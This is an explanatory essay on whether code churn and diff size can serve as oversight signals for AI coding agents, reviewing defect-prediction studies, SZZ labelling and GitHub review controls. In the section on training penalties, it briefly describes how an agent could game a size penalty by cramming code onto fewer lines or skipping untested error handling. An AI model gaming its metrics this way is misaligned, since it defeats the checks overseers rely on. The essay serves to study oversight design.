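# Code Churn and Change Size as Oversight Signals for Autonomous Software Agents

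## Diffs, churn and the ways an agent's edits are overseen

Code churn measures how much a software component changes over weeks or months, while change size measures how much code a single change alters. For more than twenty years, researchers have used both to predict where bugs will appear in code written by people. The measures matter again because AI agents now write code faster than anyone can read it closely, and a line count is easy to compute. Whether a line count can identify risky changes depends on exactly what it includes and how people intend to use it.

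### How a change gets into a codebase

Most teams keep their code in a version control system, usually Git, which stores past versions of every file. When a programmer edits a file, Git can compare the old and new versions line by line and produce a list of differences, called a diff. A diff normally shows only added and deleted lines, so correcting one word in a line appears as one deletion and one addition.

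The programmer saves the edit as a commit, a recorded step with an author, a date and a message. Commits collect on a branch, a parallel line of work where unfinished code can't break anything for other people. When the work looks done, the programmer opens a pull request, which proposes merging the branch into the main code. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, the pull request page shows the description, the commits, the diff and the results of automated checks such as tests. Reviewers comment on the diff, and the branch can be merged once the required reviews and checks are in place, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. If the merged code causes problems, someone can revert it. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes a revert as a new pull request that undoes the earlier merge, so researchers can count reverts.

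*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. In each round, a surrounding program sends the model the task and everything that has happened so far. The model's reply may contain tool calls, such as opening a file, changing lines or running the tests. The program carries these out, in some set-ups only after a person has agreed, and adds the results to the record for the next round. Given a feature to build, an agent might search the code for the relevant place, edit until it compiles, and then keep editing until the tests pass. Most agents can also write the commit, and some open the pull request. Many commits carry a line naming the agent as co-author, but users can switch that off, so counts of agent code miss some of it. Robbes and colleagues used such traces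 to estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

People can step in at every tool call or only at the end. With GitHub's own agent, Copilot, most oversight comes at the end. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that Copilot works on a separate branch and doesn't merge its own changes. Where a repository requires approvals, the person who asked for the work can't supply one, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to loosen these controls by letting automated workflows run on the agent's changes without a person's permission (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Since September, they can also let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*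 (2026) explains that this option is off by default and that administrators can limit it to chosen file paths.

It is less clear how much humans read. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human figure of about 14%. Yet *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites another study from the same year in which most AI-generated pull requests got no human review. These findings may conflict because only one counts reviews by bots, or because the projects differ. Maintainers do turn away a fair number of agent pull requests. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), they merged about 71% of 33,596, ranging from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex.

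An agent edit is any change that an autonomous software agent writes with little human direction. Suppose one adds 120 lines and deletes 30. It changes 100 lines in one file, 40 in another and 10 in a third, and the component containing them has 2,000 lines and 20 files after the edit. Its diff size, the number of lines a change adds, deletes or modifies, is 120 + 30 = 150.

The size of this edit also depends on how modified lines are counted. The simple sum counts a modified line as a deletion plus an addition, while *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) counts it once. That study takes the size of each block of consecutive changed lines, with $D$ deletions and $A$ additions, as $\max(D, A)$, then adds up the blocks. By this method, the edit is 120 lines if all 30 deletions are in blocks with at least as many additions as deletions, and 150 if no block contains both. A rule that catches everything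 over 130 lines could therefore catch this edit or miss it, depending on the counting script. (The study also excludes comments and blank lines, which could lower the number further.) From here on, the figure for this edit is the simple sum, 150.

### Three things called churn

Nagappan and Ball used "churn" to mean the changes made to a component over a period of time in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), and the word has the same meaning here. They measured churn in the 2,465 binaries, or compiled files, that make up Windows Server 2003, from its release to its first service pack. Each churn figure combines many commits by many people. Relative churn is churn divided by the component's size, its file count or a similar base.

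Other researchers apply the word to a single pull request. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) sums additions and deletions over a pull request's commits $c$, leaving out merge commits:

$$\text{Churn}(PR) = \sum_{c \in PR} (\text{additions}_c + \text{deletions}_c)$$

The number of lines added and deleted, summed over commits, is close to diff size, the size of the final diff. "Diff size" is the better name for it, but the two can differ. If an agent writes 100 lines in one commit and replaces all of them in the next, the sum is 100 + 200 = 300, while the final diff shows 100 added lines. Since agents work by trying something and correcting it, the sum partly measures how often the agent committed its work.

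Industry reports often use "churn" in a third sense, for rework, meaning code that is rewritten soon after it was added. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), a report from the code-analytics company GitClear, counts a line as churned if someone reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks of its author pushing it to the repository. Unlike churn in the other two senses, rework cannot be known when the change arrives. Reviewers can check diff size before the merge, but rework is at most a late sign that something was wrong.

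Rework is also easy to mismeasure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) defines churn as the number of follow-up commits to a pull request's most-changed file within 90 days, divided by the number of lines the pull request changed. Anthropic's agent Claude Code scores much better than humans on this measure, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3. But its median pull request was also longer, at 495 lines against 52. Both the scores and the sizes differ by a factor of about ten, and the raw counts of follow-up commits hardly differed, so most of the apparent advantage probably comes from dividing by size.

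*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares how soon agent and human code is modified after merging, using many defensible set-ups. When every line counted as an independent observation, code from the autonomous agent Devin was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. That fell to 3 once the statistics allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

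### Defects, and finding the change that caused them

A defect is a fault that makes a program behave in a way its developers didn't intend. Nobody has a full list of the defects in a large program, so studies count the ones people reported or fixed. Those counts are enough to study which components are buggy. To study which changes are risky, researchers must also trace each fix back to the defect-inducing change, the one that introduced the fault. Developers seldom record which change that was.

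Most studies fill the gap with SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It first finds commits that fix bugs, typically by matching commit messages to entries in a bug tracker. For each line the fix deleted or modified, it then uses Git's "blame" command to find the last earlier commit that changed the line. It discards candidates that came after the bug report. If someone repairs a crash a month later by rewriting two of the agent's 120 lines, SZZ traces those two lines to the agent edit and labels it defect-inducing. But if the agent forgot to handle an empty input and the repair only inserts the missing check, SZZ has no old line to look up, so the agent edit keeps its clean label.

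The second case is common. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, had unusually good reference data, because Linux kernel developers have noted in their fixes since 2013 which earlier commit each one repairs. Of 76,046 such fixes, 17.47% only add lines. More than 13% of the commits at fault share no file with the fix. Newer tools haven't solved the problem of added lines. Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *SZZBench*, ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations on artificial project histories. In the 14 histories where the fix only adds code, no configuration identified any commit.

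Overall, Lyu and colleagues found that between 40% and 59% of the commits picked out by six versions of SZZ were truly at fault, depending on the version (precision). The versions found between 43% and 58% of all the commits at fault (recall). The answer key is also flawed, because the developers' note clearly pointed to the cause in only 81% of a hand-checked sample of 383 fixes. The Linux test also skips the first step of SZZ, which is finding the fixes. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which half of the supposed bug fixes weren't bug fixes, because people had filed improvements and other requests as bugs.

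Some of these errors would only weaken a correlation between size and defects, but others could create one. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) lists the variants of SZZ that researchers built to screen out misleading candidates such as formatting changes, merges and refactorings (reorganising code without altering what it does). One variant, L-SZZ, selects the largest candidate commit, so data labelled with it is already biased towards showing that large changes cause bugs. Plain SZZ has a weaker form of this bias. When a fix alters a nearby line that didn't cause the bug, SZZ can wrongly blame the commit that last changed that line, and this is more likely to be a large commit because large commits change more lines. It is hard to tell how far this inflates the published correlations.

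*SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) reports that 8 of 15 public defect-prediction datasets relied on the basic version of SZZ for their labels. It also cites an experiment in which mislabelling by basic SZZ did not considerably reduce the accuracy of prediction models, though mislabelling by one of the refined versions did.

Counting reverts is an alternative to SZZ, but it has its own problems. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and reported revert rates of 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Three other agents did not differ significantly from humans. Kraishan identified reverts by searching for revert-style messages among later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. This misses code that was rewritten without such a message and, as described, might also count the revert of an unrelated change to the same file. Even a true revert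 doesn't always indicate a defect. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome because teams also undo changes for redesigns or other maintenance.

### Flag, limit, penalty

The mildest way a team can use a measure is to flag a change for closer review without blocking it. Just-in-time defect prediction works this way, with a model estimating the risk of each commit as it arrives. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes about 1.33 seconds per commit.

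Judging a flagging rule requires the base rate, the share of all changes that are harmful. If 100 of 1,000 agent edits are harmful, the base rate is 10%. A size rule that flags 200 of those edits, 60 of them harmful, has a precision of 60/200, or 30%, and a recall of 60/100, or 60%. Flagging 200 edits at random would catch about 20 harmful ones, a precision of 10%, so the rule triples the number of harmful edits a reviewer sees but still misses 40. The rule is useful whether size causes defects or merely accompanies hard tasks, as long as the correlation holds for the changes being reviewed.

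Any size rule will miss some harmful changes. Hesamolhokama and colleagues give the example of a commit that only moves a file to another folder. The change is tiny and leaves the file's contents the same, but the program no longer builds because a second file, which the commit doesn't touch, still refers to the old location.

A limit is a cap that an agent can't exceed without permission. GitHub can already block a merge until required checks pass, and one of those checks could be a script that compares diff size with a maximum. Some reviewers seem to apply a rough cap by hand. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists "oversized" as a reason for rejecting agents' pull requests but not human ones, although 67.9% of the rejections in the sample had no clear reason.

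A limit on change size needs stronger evidence than a flag does, because a mistaken flag only takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a mistaken limit blocks useful work. For example, renaming a function everywhere it occurs produces a long diff but carries little risk. A limit also changes what gets submitted, because the agent or the person directing it will do something else instead, such as splitting the work into pieces or leaving out the tests. Precision and recall measured on past changes can't show whether that substitute is safer than the large change would have been. Finding out requires imposing the limit on some projects or tasks and comparing the results with those from projects or tasks without it.

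A penalty acts earlier, during training. In its simplest form the agent's score becomes $R - \lambda S$, where $R$ is the reward for the task, $S$ is the size of the edit and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developers choose. This is a special case of an impact penalty, which lowers the score in proportion to how far the agent changes its surroundings. Training then favours whatever reduces $S$ without reducing $R$ much. Smaller and more careful edits would do that, but so would cramming several statements onto one line or skipping error handling that the tests don't exercise.

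Studies of human programmers provide little evidence about which of these to expect, because the programmers mostly weren't trying to keep a line count down. The direct test would be to train agents with and without the penalty and count the defects in their work, using a measure of defects that doesn't depend on size. SZZ labels would be a poor choice because SZZ traces bugs through the lines that a fix deletes or changes, and an agent that learned to leave out error checks would cause bugs that people fix by adding lines.

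## Relative churn and defect density

In a 2005 study of Windows Server 2003, Nagappan and Ball found that the amount of change in a component was a strong predictor of its defect density when measured relative to the component's size, but a poor one when measured in absolute terms.

### The Windows Server 2003 study

The 2,465 binaries were built from 44.97 million lines of code in 96,189 files. The study compared each binary's churn between the release and Service Pack 1, a later bundle of updates, with its defect density (defects per thousand lines) in the service pack version.

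"Churned lines" in their formulas are lines added or changed between the two versions, and "lines worked on" includes deleted lines as well. The churn count is the number of changes to the binary's files, and weeks of churn is the total time those files were open for editing. From these they built eight ratios:

| Measure | Formula | Rank correlation with defect density |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | churned lines / total lines | 0.883 |
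| M2 | deleted lines / total lines | 0.798 |
| M3 | files churned / file count | 0.868 |
| M4 | churn count / files churned | 0.288 |
| M5 | weeks of churn / file count | 0.729 |
| M6 | lines worked on / weeks of churn | 0.374 |
| M7 | churned lines / deleted lines | 0.288 |
| M8 | lines worked on / churn count | 0.262 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the binaries in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

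The agent edit from the previous section adds 120 lines and deletes 30 across three files, in a component that ends up with 2,000 lines and 20 files. If nothing else changed in the period, the first three ratios are:

$$M1 = \frac{120}{2000} = 6\% \qquad M2 = \frac{30}{2000} = 1.5\% \qquad M3 = \frac{3}{20} = 15\%$$

M2 would be lower if some of the 30 deletions were old versions of changed lines, because Nagappan and Ball count a changed line as churned, not deleted. M5 and M6 have no direct equivalent for most teams today because they rely on a version control system that records when a programmer checks out a file for editing, which Git doesn't do.

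Some of the ratios qualify others. If two binaries each have changes in 5 of their 20 files, they have the same M3, but their M4 values differ if the files in one changed 20 times and those in the other changed 10 times. M7 is high where developers are mostly adding features.

Nagappan and Ball fitted a regression equation that predicts defect density from all eight ratios. Its R² was 0.811, so it accounted for about 81% of the variation in defect density between binaries. M2 alone gave an R² of 0.592, and adding M3, M8 and M1 raised it to 0.802, close to the result for all eight. An equation using the absolute measures, such as total lines, churned lines and number of changes, had an R² of only 0.052. (The paper prints an adjusted R² of 0.49 for the absolute measures, which looks like a typo for 0.049.)

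To check that the equation hadn't just fitted noise, they estimated it on 1,645 randomly chosen binaries and used it to predict defect density in the other 820. The predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.929, and three more random splits gave values between 0.89 and 0.93. So the equation works on binaries that weren't used to estimate it, at least when they come from the same product and service pack.

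Nagappan and Ball also sorted the binaries into fault-prone and not fault-prone, and got about 89% right. This figure is harder to interpret because they don't give the share of binaries in each class. A binary counted as fault-prone if its defect density was above a cut-off slightly below the average. Defects usually cluster in a minority of components, so perhaps most binaries fell below the cut-off. If 80% did, labelling every binary "not fault-prone" would be right 80% of the time.

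### From binaries to single edits

Each binary in this study accumulated changes from many people over the whole interval between two releases. Binaries with a larger share of changed code had more defects per line, but that could be true even if large edits were no riskier than small ones.

Suppose two binaries have 20,000 lines each, and one receives 200 edits of 10 lines while the other receives 20 edits of 50 lines. Every edit has a 5% chance of introducing a defect, regardless of its size. On average, the first binary ends up with 2,000 churned lines and 10 defects, and the second with 1,000 churned lines and 1 defect. The binary with more churn has ten times the defect density, even though its edits were smaller and every edit was equally risky.

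M8, the average number of lines worked on per change, is the ratio closest to the size of a single change. It has the weakest correlation of the eight, at 0.262. Adding M8 to the regression after M2 and M3 raised R² from 0.685 to 0.769, so average change size was still relevant. But M8 is an average over a whole binary, and a binary with one enormous change and many tiny ones can have the same M8 as a binary where every change was medium-sized. Predicting which individual changes are risky requires data on individual changes, which the next section covers.

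Dividing by component size also makes the measure depend on which component is edited. The same 120 added lines give an M1 of 6% in a component of 2,000 lines but about 0.7% in one of about 18,000 lines, the average size of a Windows binary in the study. That difference is appropriate if the risk depends on how much of a component has recently changed, but misleading if it depends on how much new code a reviewer has to understand, because the reviewer has the same 120 lines to read in both cases.

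### A shared denominator

M1 is churned lines divided by total lines, and defect density is defects divided by total lines. Dividing two quantities by the same number can make them correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other. Here are four invented binaries:

| Binary | Total lines | Churned lines | Defects | M1 | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 400 | 8 | 4.0% | 0.80 |
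| B | 100,000 | 400 | 12 | 0.4% | 0.12 |
| C | 100,000 | 600 | 8 | 0.6% | 0.08 |
| D | 10,000 | 600 | 12 | 6.0% | 1.20 |

Churned lines and defects are uncorrelated here. Of the two binaries with 400 churned lines, one has 8 defects and the other 12, and the same is true of the two with 600. Neither is correlated with size. Yet M1 and defect density have a rank correlation of 0.8 and a linear correlation of 0.998. The two small binaries score high on both ratios because both ratios divide by size.

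Statisticians have known about this for a long time. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* uses Karl Pearson's name for it, "spurious correlation", and derives an approximate size for the effect. If three quantities are independent and the first two are each divided by the third, the two ratios correlate at about

$$r \approx \frac{v_3^2}{\sqrt{(v_1^2 + v_3^2)(v_2^2 + v_3^2)}}$$

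where each $v$ is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. When all three vary equally, $r$ is 0.5. When the denominator varies twice as much as the other two, it is 0.8.

The approximation assumes fairly small variation, and binaries probably differ too much in size for that. But if each $v$ is the standard deviation of a logarithm, the formula is exact for the logarithms of the ratios, and taking logarithms doesn't change a rank correlation. For arithmetic alone to produce M1's 0.883, size would have to vary about 2.7 times as much, on a log scale, as either churn or defects. That seems unlikely, since churn and defects presumably also varied a lot between binaries. A correlation of about 0.5 would be much easier to reach.

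In real software, churn and defects also tend to rise with size, which weakens the spurious correlation. If both rose in exact proportion to size, dividing by size would remove its influence. A spurious correlation remains when both rise more slowly than that, and there is some evidence that defects do. D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes, in *Evaluating Defect Prediction Approaches*, cite work on Mozilla, ten KOffice products and two commercial systems in which smaller modules had proportionally more defects. It also seems plausible for churn in a service pack, because a repair can take ten lines whether the binary is large or small.

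The correlations in the Windows data fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the share of code changed really were what matters. The four ratios that divide by the binary's size, in lines or files, correlate with defect density at 0.73 to 0.88, while the other four reach only 0.26 to 0.37. In Nagappan and Ball's favour, they report that transforming the absolute measures, for instance by taking logarithms, didn't markedly improve the fit. If small size were driving the densities, a model containing the logarithm of total lines should have picked up some of that effect, unless a few tiny binaries had such extreme densities that even a logarithm fitted them badly.

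Software researchers have discussed a closely related problem at length. Many older studies plotted defect density against component size and concluded that small components are the most defect-prone, or that some medium size is best. El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, argued that these curves are artefacts of plotting a quantity divided by size against size itself, which pushes the correlation downwards. Dividing both variables by size, as with M1 and defect density, pushes it upwards. They illustrated the point with deaths from lung cancer, which rise with the number of cigarettes smoked. Dividing the death rate by packs smoked per day makes the lightest smokers appear to be at the greatest risk and suggests an "optimal" habit of about three-quarters of a pack. The Shape of Code's *Plotting artifacts when the axis involves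 lines of code* (2019) describes the same artefact in a plot of lines written per hour against module size.

Outside software, *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited* (Kronmal, 1993) examined regressions in which the outcome or one of the predictors is a ratio. Kronmal complained that researchers had largely ignored earlier warnings. Nagappan and Ball's main equation has ratios on both sides.

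However, a correlation between ratios isn't always misleading. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that this depends on whether the causes act on the ratios or on the absolute amounts. Rewriting 10% of a component may disturb its design about equally whether it has 2,000 lines or 20,000, and in that case the ratio is the natural thing to measure.

Even a spurious correlation can help reviewers decide where to look. In the invented example, ranking by M1 sends them to binaries A and D, which have 20 defects in 20,000 lines, while B and C have 20 defects in 200,000. If reading time is scarce, A and D are the right choice. But ranking the binaries from smallest to largest would pick the same two without measuring churn, so a fair test of M1 has to measure what it adds once size is known.

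Some other measures have failed that kind of test. Never Work in Theory's *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (2011) reviews a study by El Emam and colleagues that repeated earlier experiments on measures of program design but controlled for code size. Size explained all the significant variation, leaving the design measures with no predictive power. Nagappan and Ball didn't report the equivalent check for M1, which would predict the number of defects from churned lines and total lines as separate variables.

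### Earlier and later tests

Before the Windows research, Munson and Elbaum studied change as a predictor of faults in a 1998 study of an embedded system with 300,000 lines and 3,700 modules. According to Nagappan and Ball, churn measures were among those most highly correlated with problem reports. Munson and Elbaum measured churn by changes in a module's complexity, while Nagappan and Ball counted lines. A passage quoted in yegor256's lecture slides *Code Churn* distinguishes churn from "code delta", the net increase or decrease between two versions. A module that gains 500 lines and loses 500 others has a delta of zero in lines, but a lot of churn.

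In the same year, *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 1998) found that a module's change history predicted its faults better than its length did. The best model added up contributions from every past change, giving the most weight to large, recent ones. A module that was on average a year older than an otherwise similar one had roughly a third fewer faults. This supports the idea that recent change adds risk that size alone doesn't capture.

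Nagappan and Ball studied Windows Server 2003 again in *Using Software Dependencies and Churn Metrics to Predict Field Failures* (2007). This time they measured absolute churn in 2,075 binaries between Windows 2000 and the release of Windows Server 2003, and used the number of failures in the six months after release as the outcome, rather than a density. Failures had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the number of lines changed, 0.64 with the number of changes and 0.65 with the number of files changed.

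Absolute churn predicts defects reasonably well in these figures, where the outcome is a count. It did badly in the 2005 comparison partly because the outcome there was defects per line. Large binaries tend to have a lot of churn and a lot of defects, but dividing defects by size removes much of the variation that churn could have predicted. Size could also produce the correlation with defect counts, though, because large binaries have more code to change and more code that can fail.

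The 2007 study also measured dependencies, such as one binary calling functions in another, on the theory that a change in one place forces changes elsewhere. Together, churn and dependencies gave an R² of 0.629. Predictions of whether a binary would fail at all had precision between 71% and 76% and recall between 72% and 78% across five random splits. The results don't show how much of this predictive power is due to churn. They also come from the same operating system as the 2005 study, so they are only a partial replication.

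D'Ambros and colleagues offer a more independent test. They compared 25 ways of predicting defects in five open-source Java systems, including parts of the Eclipse programming environment and the search library Lucene. The unit was a class, a much smaller piece of code than a Windows binary, and the outcome was the defects reported in the six months after a release. They didn't test M1 to M8. Their closest equivalent was a bundle of measures from the change history, including lines added and removed, number of revisions, number of authors and past bug fixes. (One item in it that they call "codechurn" is lines added minus lines deleted, which is what Munson and Elbaum would call a delta.)

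One of their tasks was to tell classes with at least one defect from classes with none, so there was no shared denominator to inflate the results. They scored each method by the area under a curve, which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen defective class above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. The change history beat lines of code on all five systems:

| System | Change history | Lines of code alone |
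|---|---|---|
| Eclipse JDT Core | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| Mylyn | 0.864 | 0.823 |
| Equinox | 0.876 | 0.839 |
| Eclipse PDE UI | 0.853 | 0.802 |
| Lucene | 0.881 | 0.636 |

This is better evidence than the Windows correlations that change provides information that size does not. But on four of the systems, the advantage over counting lines is about 0.02 to 0.05. The bundle also contains a lot besides the amount of change, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from churn. The number of revisions alone did worse than lines of code on two of the five systems and tied on a third.

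The ranking of methods was also unstable. When D'Ambros and colleagues combined all the measures and let three learning algorithms select among them, the algorithms often selected different ones. All three selected measures of the code itself most often, although these had performed worse than change history when tested separately. The researchers concluded that readers should take their results "with a (huge) grain of salt" and suggested tuning a predictor to the project at hand. They also cite studies in which models trained on one project did poorly on others. There is therefore little reason to expect an equation fitted to Windows in 2005 to give the right numbers for a different codebase, even if the general link between change and defects holds there.

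Later studies also suggest that line counts are a rather crude measure of change. Giger, Pinzger and Gall (2011) found in *Comparing Fine-Grained Source Code Changes And Code Churn For Bug Prediction* that a finer-grained record of source code changes predicted bugs in Eclipse files significantly better than the number of lines modified. Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues reported in *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* that bursts of repeated changes predicted defects in Windows Vista better than churn did.

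### From a correlation to a maximum

Nagappan and Ball suggested using their regression to set a limit on churn. A team would first decide the highest defect density it could accept, then fit a new equation with M1 as the outcome and defect density and the other seven ratios as predictors. Entering the acceptable density would give the "maximum allowable" M1. They also planned to develop standards for all eight measures to guide developers on how much change to allow.

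An equation that predicts churn from defect density gives the average churn of binaries with a given density, not the churn at which density would reach the highest level the team accepts. Suppose M1 were the only predictor, its linear correlation with density were 0.8, and the team could accept a density one standard deviation above average. Predicting M1 from density would put the churn limit 0.8 standard deviations above average. The original equation predicts density from M1, and solving it for M1 would put the limit 1/0.8, or 1.25, standard deviations above average.

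The calculation also holds the other ratios, M2 to M8, fixed while M1 varies, but M1 has a rank correlation of 0.83 with M2 and 0.80 with M3. A team that churned fewer lines would probably delete fewer lines and touch fewer files too, and the equation doesn't describe what happens then.

The larger problem is that high churn may result from poor code rather than cause defects. The service pack contained reliability and security fixes and relatively few new features. A badly written binary would have needed many repairs before the service pack and would probably still have had many defects after it. High churn and high defect density would then occur together even if every repair improved the code. Capping churn in that binary would leave known bugs unfixed. The Windows data are consistent with both this explanation and one in which the changes themselves introduced the defects, and the case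 for a limit depends entirely on the second.

Software engineering has set similar limits before, on the size of components. El-Emam and colleagues list several American military standards that capped a module at 100 or 200 statements, and many textbooks recommended still lower limits. They then looked for a size above which the risk of a fault rises sharply, using two C++ systems and one Java system with 69 to 174 classes each. They found no such point on any of four size measures, and risk rose smoothly with size. A team can still choose a maximum in that case, but it has to weigh the defects the limit would prevent against the useful work it would block, and a correlation between size and defects doesn't measure either.

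A cap on M1 would also treat identical edits differently for reasons unrelated to their content. Because relative churn accumulates over a period, the cap would block whichever edit pushed the component over the limit, even if that edit fixed a serious bug and the earlier ones were careless. M1 also depends on where the component's boundaries are drawn. The running example, at 6%, would exceed a 5% cap. If the component were merged with an untouched neighbour of the same size, M1 would fall to 120/4000, or 3%, and the same edit would pass.

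## The size of a single change

Reviewers decide on one pull request at a time, so knowing how much a whole component has changed helps them only indirectly. Researchers began predicting the risk of individual changes around 2000, and the number of lines added was among the first measures they tried.

### From components to changes

In 2000, Mockus and Weiss estimated the chance that a modification to the 5ESS telephone network switch would cause a failure. They used logistic regression, which combines several measurements into a probability. According to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013), the measurements included lines added, files modified and subsystems touched. Modifications were riskier when they touched more subsystems and safer when more experienced programmers made them. Each prediction could still cover many changes,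 because one modification request could contain several smaller requests, each with several changes.

Kamei and colleagues applied the idea to single changes. They called it "just-in-time" because the warning arrives when the programmer submits the change and still remembers the reasons for it. Their data covered more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects, and they described each change with 14 measures that many later studies reused:

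| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | subsystems, directories and files modified; entropy (how evenly the change spreads over its files) |
| Size | lines added; lines deleted; lines in the files before the change |
| Purpose | whether the change fixes a defect |
| History | number of developers who had edited the files before; average time since the files last changed; number of distinct previous changes to them |
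| Experience | the author's earlier changes; the same with recent ones weighted more; the same within the subsystem |

For most projects, the SZZ algorithm was used to decide which changes had introduced defects. The exception was a telephone switching system with tens of millions of lines of code, where engineers had traced each failed update to its cause by hand.

On average, the model caught 64% of the defect-inducing changes (recall), and 34% of the changes it flagged were defect-inducing (precision). It classified 68% of all changes correctly, but a model that flagged nothing would have classified about 80% correctly in the open-source projects. A typical open-source project in the study received 9.4 changes a day, 1.9 of them defect-inducing. Kamei and colleagues calculated that the model would flag 3.4 changes a day in such a project, of which about 1.3 would be defect-inducing and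 2.1 would be false alarms.

All of these figures depend heavily on how changes are labeled. In Kamei and colleagues' data, 5% of changes to Mozilla were defect-inducing. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues put the share at 29.9%, using a much smaller sample of Mozilla's history and without checking each supposed fix against the bug tracker.

Lines added and lines deleted were correlated, so Kamei and colleagues followed Nagappan and Ball and divided both by the size of the files before the change. Adding more lines relative to file size raised the risk in both open-source and commercial projects, as did modifying more files. But the effect of each measure in a regression depends on which others are included, so these results can't show how well a plain line count would predict risk by itself.

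### Counting added lines

The best evidence for using a plain line count to predict defects came from a study of much more elaborate methods. By 2020, researchers were training neural networks to predict defects from the commit message and the changed code. Two prominent examples were DeepJIT and its successor, CC2Vec. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assembled 310,370 commits from six open-source projects to test how well these networks performed on new data. It also introduced a logistic regression whose only input was the number of lines added.

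The main comparison used three years of commits from each project, with every model trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the rest. The scores below are areas under the curve, as in the comparison by D'Ambros and colleagues, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the scores for a logistic regression on the 14 measures of Kamei and colleagues.

| Project | Lines added | DeepJIT | CC2Vec | 14 measures |
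|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qt | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.665 |
| OpenStack | 0.749 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.725 |
| Eclipse JDT | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.674 |
| Eclipse Platform | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.640 |
| Gerrit | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.657 |
| Go | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.673 |

The line-count model had the highest average and beat both networks on four of the six projects. It also trained about 81,000 times faster than CC2Vec.

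Once a logistic regression with lines added as its only input has learned that more added lines mean more risk, it ranks commits by lines added. Its mean score of 0.725 therefore means that if you pick one defect-inducing commit and one clean commit from the same project, the defect-inducing one has more added lines about 72% of the time. Any training data that shows this relationship produces the same ranking, so the model scored exactly the same when Zeng and colleagues trained it on the other five projects, while the two networks lost about 4%.

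The networks may have been measuring size as well. Zeng and colleagues found that DeepJIT's published code didn't use the text of the changed code, although the paper described a version that did. It replaced each changed file with the same short label, up to ten labels per commit, so this part of the input was close to a count of files. The predictions got worse when Zeng and colleagues replaced the labels with the real code.

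The line count may have performed well partly because of biases in SZZ. SZZ tends to label large commits as defect-inducing, and it can never label a commit that only deletes code that way, because such a commit leaves no lines to trace. Zeng and colleagues argue that SZZ's flaws don't directly affect their comparison, since all the models used the same labels. However, a model that ranks by added lines matches these biases automatically, while a network has to learn them from examples. With perfect labels, I expect the line count would keep some of its predictive power, but it might no longer outperform the other models.

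Newer models have outperformed the count of lines added. *CCRep* (2023), which starts from a model already trained on large amounts of code, improved on the line count by 5.6% on average. A 2026 system by Hesamolhokama and colleagues, which records how the parts of a project relate to each other, beat it on 10 of 11 Apache projects. Lines added is a good baseline because it takes almost no compute and sophisticated methods took years to beat it.

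### Changes of one line

Most very small changes are fairly safe. *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (Purushothaman and Perry, 2005) examined the change and defect history of a software project, focusing on very small edits. Kondo and Ubayashi (2024) report that half of the changes in that study altered fewer than 10 lines, and 10% altered at most one. In an earlier version of the work, Purushothaman and Perry estimated that a one-line change has less than a 4% chance of introducing an error.

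That is a low risk for a change but potentially a high risk for a line. If every line carried an independent 4% risk, the running example, an agent edit of 150 lines, would contain an error with probability

$$1 - 0.96^{150} \approx 99.8\%$$

The risk of a defect seems to grow much more slowly than the size of a change. In the six open-source projects studied by Kamei and colleagues, the average change altered between 38 and 149 lines, depending on the project, and between 5% and 36% of changes introduced defects. That is between 0.05 and 1 defect-inducing change per 100 lines changed. Less than 4% of one-line changes introduced defects, so their rate could be almost 4 per 100 lines. The comparison is rough, because the projects and defect labels differ and 4% is only an upper bound, but the gap is large.

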